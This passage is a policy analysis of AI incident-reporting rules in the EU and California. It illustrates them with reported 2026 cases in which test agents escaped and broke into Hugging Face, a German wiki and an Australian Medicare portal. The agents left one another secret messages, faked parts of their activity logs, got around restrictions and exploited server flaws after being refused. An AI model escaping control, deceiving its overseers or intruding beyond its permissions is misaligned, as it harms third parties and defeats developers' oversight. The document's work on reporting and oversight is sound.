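The duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires providers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities.

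Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days and does not explain when a national report is appropriate. If an incident affects people in six countries, the provider must decide which countries to tell. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the Act's definition of a national competent authority as either a market surveillance authority (the body that checks products on sale) or a notifying authority (the body that approves product testers). Police forces, health departments and cyber response teams do not qualify unless a country has given them one of those jobs.

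The European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident in draft guidance on high-risk AI systems. An incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, counts if it causes any of these outcomes, even indirectly:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
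- serious harm to property or the environment.

This covers far more than California's list. One death is enough, whatever kind of danger caused it, and the fictional agent that caused $200 million in damage by wiping a clinic chain's records would probably have done serious harm to property. But it requires harm, as the state laws mostly do, so none of the four outcomes covers a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone, or an escape that a developer stops before it does harm.

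The definition also fits Article 55 awkwardly because it refers to AI systems, meaning complete products, while Article 55 concerns the models inside them. This is not cleared up by the Commission's draft guidance, which expressly excludes the reports that Article 55 requires.

### The clocks in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) is a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Its Commitment 9 turns the Act's phrase "without undue delay" into fixed reporting periods. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

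| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for each report starts when the company learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, so a signatory cannot wait for proof. A company that reads about a disaster without connecting it to its own model has no deadline yet. To make that less likely, the Code requires signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report problems, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute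 (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

A company has ten days to report a death but five to report a cybersecurity breach. The periods of two, ten and fifteen days match those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk AI systems, and the drafters added the five-day period. Shorter periods for power grid failures and intrusions make some sense, because both can spread while officials wait, and it can take a while to establish why someone died.

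The five-day period matters most for frontier developers. It covers the theft of model weights even if no one has used them to hurt people yet, and it would cover the agent that logged in to a water utility's pump controls in the fictional Larkfield case. California doesn't require a report of either. But a cybersecurity breach is not one of the Act's four outcomes, so a signatory could argue that a breach alone is not legally a serious incident, and the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the law.

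The first report must cover seven things:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's role;
6. what the company has done or intends to do about it;
7. what the company recommends that the authorities do.

The company must record in the report any of these it does not yet know. A responder would get much more from this report than from California's four-item form. The last item is unusual and could be the most useful, because it lets the developer ask officials to call a particular utility.

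Signatories must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. It also describes related patterns, such as near misses. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years. The required follow-up gives analysts the second report that SB 53 makes optional, but four weeks is a long time for a responder. If a developer learned on day six that its agent had attacked a second victim, it could wait until the next update was due to report it, unless that attack counted as a new incident.

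### The Commission's template

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, its fields match the information in Commitment 9, and providers can use it to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission also made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This should reassure lawyers somewhat, but it is weaker than the protection in CIRCIA, the American cyber incident law, which keeps reports out of court. The AI Office can still investigate a company because of what the company reported.

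Companies that did not sign the Code must still report under Article 55. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025. Such companies can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission decides whether the methods are adequate. A non-signatory that reported a cyberattack on day 12 would not have missed a fixed deadline. The AI Office would have to argue that 12 days was an undue delay, and would probably cite the Code's five-day deadline as evidence of what is reasonable.

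### Incidents during testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. The breakouts of 2026 happened during testing, so the exemption could exclude many of the incidents Europeans would most like to know about. Lawyers argue in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) that the exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach.

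A Commission official answered this objection in comments that Punto Informatico quotes. He said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading fits the purpose of the Act, since an agent on the open internet is no longer just an experiment. It fits the wording less well, because "placing on the market" normally means offering a model to customers, and an escaped model has not been offered to them.

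The Commission has two narrower arguments. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology companies, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties for it. But OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The second argument, which unnamed people described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

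No court has considered any of this. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An escape involving only unreleased models would be the hardest case, and developers usually test their most capable models before release.

### Where a report can go from the AI Office

Suppose Larkfield sells its models in the EU, and its agent breaks into the pump controls of a water utility near Porto. An engineer learns of it on Monday morning. Larkfield follows the Code and reports on Saturday, the last day allowed, naming the utility and recommending that someone warn it. The utility and Portugal's national cybersecurity centre could both act on the warning.

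The AI Act does not require the AI Office to contact either of them, read the report by a deadline, or staff a weekend desk. Article 55 also lacks the duty to review that California places on Cal OES. The table separates what the Act provides from what would have to happen in practice for the report to be passed on.

| Possible destination | What the AI Act provides | What would have to happen in practice |
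|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Developers report to them "as appropriate"; the AI Office must answer certain requests from them within 30 days | The developer picks the right country, or the AI Office forwards the report unasked |
| The AI Board, on which every member state has a representative | The AI Office informs it when it uses its formal powers over model providers | A representative alerts someone at home who can respond |
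| National cyber response teams, and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA | No duty to tell them | An official recognises the threat and knows whom to call |
| Police and health authorities | No duty to tell them | The same, in the right country |
| EU crisis arrangements | No link to Article 55 reports | Someone senior in the Commission raises the alarm |
| Governments outside the EU | The Commission may share confidential information under a suitable agreement | Such an agreement is already in place |

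However, the Act does not forbid an official from calling Porto. Article 55 puts the reports under the Act's general confidentiality rules, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance*. These rules require officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, but do not affect the rights and obligations of the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. A cautious official could therefore send the utility a short warning without Larkfield's technical details. This exception preserves whatever authority officials already have to warn people, but does not oblige them to use it.

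Incident reports pass much more reliably from national authorities to the Commission than in the other direction. A national authority that learns of a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system must immediately notify the Commission, whether or not it has acted on the incident (ai-act-law.eu). The Act has no matching rule for reports that reach the Commission first. This is partly because legislators gave the AI Office sole charge of model providers, so as a regulator it has less need to consult national authorities. The Office also supervises products that a developer builds on its own model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. For a frontier developer's chatbot, it does the job that a national market surveillance authority would otherwise do.

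Sending the report to a market surveillance authority, which can order a product off the market, would not help the utility much. National cyber response teams (CSIRTs) are much better placed to help. Under the EU's network security directive, NIS2, a CSIRT that gets an early warning from a covered company should reply within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the company asks for it. The AI Office may well have good contacts with these teams, since member states and the Commission already cooperate closely on cybersecurity. But the AI Act does not require such contacts, and whether the warning reached Porto that weekend would probably depend on how good they were.

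An incident involving a pathogen would require different contacts. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which runs an Early Warning and Response System that connects health ministries during cross-border health threats, so Commission staff could reach every ministry quickly. The AI Act does not connect the AI Office to this system. It also creates no path to the police. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires companies that host users' content to tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is not settled how far that duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

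For the worst emergencies, the Commission has ARGUS, an internal alert network that links its departments, and the member states can coordinate through the Council's crisis arrangements. The AI Office could presumably use ARGUS like any other part of the Commission. It would first have to decide that a developer's report described an emergency, and the AI Act contains no criteria for making that decision.

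### The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reports

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has much better onward routing. It covers the security of hardware and software products, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after that.

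The reports go through a single platform run by ENISA and reach ENISA and a national CSIRT at the same time. The CSIRT must normally pass them on without delay to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold, but can hold a report back for security reasons in exceptional circumstances. ENISA may also share the information with EU-CyCLONe, the member states' network for managing large cyber crises. The legislators settled in advance most of the questions that an AI Office official would face if an incident report arrived at the weekend.

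Few AI incident reports would take this route, because the law covers attacks on a manufacturer's own products. If criminals took over a coding assistant that Larkfield's customers had installed on their computers, Larkfield would probably have to report it within 24 hours. It probably wouldn't have to report an attack by its own agent on someone else, because its products would still be as secure as before. The law also mostly excludes models that customers use only through an online service.

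If the agent got into the Porto utility through an unknown flaw in a pump controller, the controller's manufacturer would have to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning of the attack. CSIRTs in other countries could then warn utilities that use the same equipment, though the report might not mention that an AI agent was responsible. The duty to report could also be disputed, because the law defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor" and an agent trying to finish a test may not be one. A sensible manufacturer would report the flaw anyway. If the agent instead used a leaked password, as it did in the original Larkfield case, the manufacturer would have no flaw to report.

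### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports. A company would file once, and a system run by ENISA would send the information to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covers reports under five laws, on network security, data protection, financial services, electronic identity and critical infrastructure, but not reports under Article 55 of the AI Act.

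The single entry point would mostly help victims. A hacked bank could file one report instead of the several it files now, and return to fixing its systems sooner. A developer would still have to send its Article 55 report to the AI Office separately, and the CSIRTs would see the bank's and the developer's reports together only if somebody compared them.

Legislators could add Article 55 to the list and have the system copy every report of a cyberattack to the CSIRT in the victim's country. This would solve the Porto problem with fairly little extra work, since the Code already requires signatories to name the victim where they can. It would do less for biological threats, because neither ENISA nor the CSIRTs have the expertise or contacts to handle them. Companies might object that wider circulation makes leaks more likely, which is a fair concern for reports that may describe an unfixed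 weakness.

### What the AI Office can do to a developer

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information, and can fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the provider's online interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

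The AI Office can ask questions, order measures and punish, but it is weakest at warning others, the fourth power a recipient of incident reports might have. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a company that sells data protection software, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

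These regulatory powers would be slow to use in an emergency. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, and may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it asks for any measure. A staff member can't order a shutdown at short notice. The power to restrict or recall a model also concerns models on the market, so if an unreleased model escaped from a test, there would be nothing to recall and the developer would have to stop it. California's proposed shutdown order would at least take effect immediately.

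The EU AI Act Newsletter reported in June 2026 that the AI Office had relied mainly on informal compliance dialogues since the previous year and would use formal powers where these proved insufficient. The Office may be short of staff, as The Next Web put the unit that holds the new powers at 36 people.

### The reports of summer 2026

The AI Office is known to have received at least one incident report. On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the office about the Hugging Face break-in, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. Commission officials then said that both developers had told them about the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks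 with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did not say whether Anthropic had filed a formal report or only briefed them.

It is much less clear what happened with DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used it to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), an EFE report carried by ABC Color.

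On 7 September, asked about the wiki, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web took this to mean a report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. Both outlets seem to be relying on the same briefing, at which Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". The report he confirmed may have been the one about Hugging Face. He would not say when it arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether it came without undue delay even if they knew which incident it described.

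In a third, clearer OpenAI case, independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

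If Euractiv is right about the wiki, OpenAI reported its most serious known incident but neither of the lesser ones. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That reading is defensible because nothing was stolen from the wiki and, as The Next Web notes, no one has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's reporting periods clearly applied. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the agents' attempts on the site amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach.

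Outside researchers found both lesser incidents, and the AI Office's channels offer little to people like them. Help Net Security describes an anonymous tool for staff and contractors of AI companies, and a complaints procedure for businesses that build products on someone else's model. The general complaints tool does not cover breaches of model providers' duties. The operator of a hijacked wiki could write to the AI Office, but not through a channel designed for such reports.

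### Binding requests and possible probes

The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data had to explain how they were complying with the transparency and copyright rules. The other set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named its recipients. The requests are legally binding and carry a deadline, and companies can be fined for sending incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

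*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the OpenAI and Anthropic hacks. Constantin, who relays the report without confirming it independently, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests. Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, adds that it is not public whether these were simple requests or formal decisions. The difference would matter if the requests concerned AI systems, because companies can ignore a simple request about a system without penalty.

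By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg adds that the probes could worsen relations with Washington, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

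More than five weeks passed between Regnier's confirmation of the Hugging Face report and the first formal requests. That pace is reasonable for a regulator building a legal case, but too slow to help a victim. Bloomberg's sources also said that in October the Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. If the Commission did not already know, the summer's reports lacked the information it needed to warn a European victim.

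The Act also does not ensure that other developers learn about such failures. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara notes that the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. He recommends both, and would also make developers report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Requiring these additional reports would settle the argument over testing, but it would also give the 36-person unit many more reports to read.

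## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were the likely source. OpenAI told the European Commission soon afterwards. California said its reporting law did not apply. Most of the important notices went from one company to another.

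### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI had signs of trouble two months earlier. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the unusual behaviour to training runs in early May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked it to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

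On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut it down that day. OpenAI reported the flaw the agents had used to JFrog, the maker of the software behind the service, on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages to one another were. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

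The notice to JFrog concerned a product fault, and OpenAI's account of these weeks mentions no notice to any outsider about the agents' behaviour.

Independent researchers cannot settle what OpenAI should have realised. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), though Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. Mission Local adds that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation had worked. The main evidence for what OpenAI knew before the attack is therefore its own account.

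### From the break-in to the first public notices

About 700 of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between Saturday 11 and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday 16 July, described an autonomous AI system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. By then the company had shut the intruder out and closed the weakness it had used. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both implied that someone had deliberately used the model for the attack, so anyone investigating that week had good reason to look for a criminal.

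OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI had caused the break-in.

On 19 July another alert at OpenAI pointed to agents misbehaving inside its research systems. The company saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they compared it quickly once they had a reason to. OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had found and made the matter public on 21 July.

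OpenAI was still finding other victims a week later. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four services during the break-in, and a few more in other tests. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly.

### Which public bodies knew

The public record is thin, particularly for the American agencies that could have helped.

| Public body | What the record shows |
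|---|---|
| FBI | Hugging Face had told "law enforcement agencies" by 16 July, but did not name them |
| CISA | Neither company's announcement mentions it |
| Cal OES | An official said on 10 August that the event was not reportable; whether OpenAI told the office anyway is not public |
| European Commission, which includes the AI Office | Its spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it |
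| French and other national authorities | Neither company's announcement mentions them |

A company may have told an agency without naming it publicly. Hugging Face has offices in New York and Paris, so it could have gone to the FBI, the French police or both. Victims also have good reasons to keep quiet about a criminal investigation. OpenAI's description of its initial response lists outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no public authority. The list is clearly incomplete, because it omits the notice to the Commission.

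California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may also have known early. He said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), in which the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks relayed Politico's reporting. He did not say when his office became involved or who had contacted whom.

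The earliest known notice to any public body came from the victim, Hugging Face, which reported the break-in to the police. OpenAI's earliest known notice went to the European Commission, where a specific office supervises the company's models. OpenAI may have told American agencies just as quickly, but unlike the Commission, none of them has publicly confirmed being told.

### Why California did not require a report

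Legislators questioned state officials about the hack at a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local gives his conclusion without his reasons, but they are easy to reconstruct for three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident:

- **Access to model weights.** OpenAI's list of what the agents took from Hugging Face includes credentials, a small amount of internal data and four private code repositories, but no frontier model's weights.
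- **Catastrophic harm.** The agents did two of the things that SB 53 associates with catastrophe, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But they killed nobody, and the known damage is nowhere near $1 billion.
- **Loss of control.** This describes the event almost perfectly, except that the category also requires a death or bodily injury.

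The fourth category, deception, is much harder to dismiss because it does not require anyone to be hurt. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception of OpenAI. But Küsters, summarising a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that concealment was not the main problem. By his account, some of the agents' written reasoning seems to have acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate, and OpenAI's difficulty was finding such passages among millions of records.

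SB 53 also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply to agents that deceived OpenAI itself. A company lawyer could argue that a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off encourages every kind of evasion, including deception.

The deception must also have demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's technical report calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". It would be odd for a company to write that and also claim that the risk had barely changed. But SB 53 sets a very high threshold for catastrophe, and breaking into a software platform to cheat on a test falls far short of it.

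On balance, the deception category could have supported a report, though the law did not clearly require one. Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, which contain the best evidence on this question. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is true but doesn't address the deception category. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53 at all.

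### Senator Wiener's claim about SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in through "multiple state pathways". The bill's wording largely supports him. It would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. A model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls could have qualified, and both happened in July.

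Wiener's claim is still open to challenge because SB 1047 also required the event to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, meaning something on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have made much the same argument about scale as under SB 53. But SB 1047 covered a wider range of events, required only an increase in risk, and did not require deception, so Wiener is probably right that a report would have been due.

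A report after 20 July would have come too late to help Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If it had treated this as a critical failure of its controls, SB 1047 could have helped more, because the Attorney General would have learned of it before the break-in. But as far as OpenAI knew at that point, the agents had damaged only its own systems, and a cautious lawyer might well have advised against reporting it.

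Supporters of SB 1047 put more weight on its other provisions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, says the state could have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to do more to prevent such incidents. An outside auditor might well have asked why OpenAI kept a test going after the alert of 27 June. The bill's kill switch requirement would have helped less, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests and its staff decided not to.

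Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight Californian members of Congress who asked Newsom to reject SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. OpenAI's leaders also opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in closely fits this description, but the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, would require developers only to watch for such events, not to report them to the state.

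### Two readings of the EU AI Act

The break-in fits poorly with the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires one of four kinds of harm. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its systems, but that is probably not serious harm to property. A large leak of personal data might have infringed fundamental rights, but the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

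The event fits the Code of Practice's five-day reporting category for cybersecurity breaches much better. But the Code cannot extend the Act, so a lot depends on whether the Act covers incidents during testing.

Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the German think tank Centre for European Policy, thinks the event probably falls outside the duty to report, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased prototype and the duty applies to providers of models already on the market.

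A Commission official has defended the other reading, that the Act applies once a model gets out of its test and affects the European market. OpenAI's technical report contains some evidence for this reading. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale in Europe, took a direct part in the break-in. Its agents read protected data on Hugging Face, and one of them copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could answer that no European customer could have bought the version involved, which lacked the product's safeguards.

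Stegmüller also mentions that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exception is a poor fit too, because it is aimed at trials a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI intended to keep this test inside.

The second reading seems better for this incident because a model already on the market was involved. OpenAI had notified the Commission by 23 July, without waiting for the question to be settled. That was within the Code's five-day limit if the period began on 20 July. According to EFE, the Commission's spokesman declined to give details of the exchange, so it is unclear whether OpenAI meant the notice as a formal report or a courtesy.

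Küsters objects that the public knows about the case only because two companies chose to disclose it. He wants the Commission to set out how developers should report serious incidents that occur before a model reaches the market. He compares this to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

### Investigations and California's lawsuit

Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI "to little avail", in Mission Local's words, and senators held a hearing on the incident on 30 September. A coalition of 15 states also asked the company to account for itself. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says it never released the model. The difference matters because some legal duties begin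 only when a company puts a model on the market.

California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI because he had approved its 2025 restructuring on conditions that included having an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. He had opened an investigation by early September and served an investigative subpoena in October. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

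The state makes two claims, and neither is for failing to report an incident under SB 53. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The second is that unsafe development and testing amounted to a public nuisance. The state supports the nuisance claim by arguing that such tests could do more damage to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users than they are worth to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, the Los Angeles Times reports. The warnings of May and June will probably be central to that argument. OpenAI can reply that its staff investigated the alerts and fixed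 the flaws they found.

The complaint also says that, by the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, about a third of the number it had admitted to the Attorney General's office. Not all of the incidents were attacks, and many may have been trivial.

The complaint also describes an agent escaping during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, detection was no longer the slowest step.

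Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two companies would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta is also asking for an order requiring changes to OpenAI's testing and the surrender of any profits from unlawful practices, which is a much bigger threat. OpenAI's spokesman said in October that the company had strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and published its findings. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

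### Whether an earlier report could have helped

Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion when it posted its notice on 16 July, so no report after the attack could have helped it much. An agency with both companies' evidence could perhaps have identified OpenAI's agents a few days sooner. That would have mattered at OpenAI, where agents were still breaking into more of its internal systems on 19 July, and investigators would not have had to search for a criminal.

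OpenAI could not have reported the attack while it was happening, because it did not know what its agents were doing. Only Hugging Face could have raised the alarm. It has since changed its systems so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

A public agency might have given Hugging Face some practical help. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams. An official with contacts at the AI companies might have arranged that access on the first day, although Hugging Face managed well without it.

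An earlier report would have been most likely to prevent the break-in if OpenAI had sent it between 27 June and 7 July, while it was deciding whether to keep testing. None of the existing recipients could have ordered OpenAI to stop. Cal OES has no such power, and the AI Office's powers over model providers did not begin until 2 August. But a duty to report would have required someone at OpenAI to write down what the agents had done and show it to senior staff, who might then have noticed that the agents were cooperating. A question from an official about whether any agent had reached the internet could have had the same effect. OpenAI might also have sent only a few reassuring lines about a fixed software flaw, and no one would have asked anything.

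Warning Hugging Face directly might have been even more useful. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it does not appear to have known about the credential use at the time. If it had looked, it could have told Hugging Face to watch for similar activity without needing to involve a government.

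Other developers benefited from hearing about the case. Stegmüller writes that its disclosure probably prompted Anthropic to check more than 140,000 of its test runs, which is how it found its own three break-ins. If OpenAI had shared what it knew about its agents when it wrote to JFrog on 6 July, Anthropic could have started checking about two weeks earlier.

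## The Australian Medicare portal and the 84 days before the government was told

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites in June 2026. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed its intruder within days and shut it out. Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI, whose security team had recorded it four weeks earlier. No Australian law required OpenAI to report it.

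### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI had given an experimental internal model a research task about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up health care usage totals.

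The website refused some of the agent's requests. The agent then found that the server would run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

Deputy prime minister Richard Marles said the portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, according to Jose and Thomas in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026). Ministers called the impact minor, which is fair as far as privacy goes. The security failure was more serious, because an intruder that can run instructions on a server may be able to do much more than read statistics.

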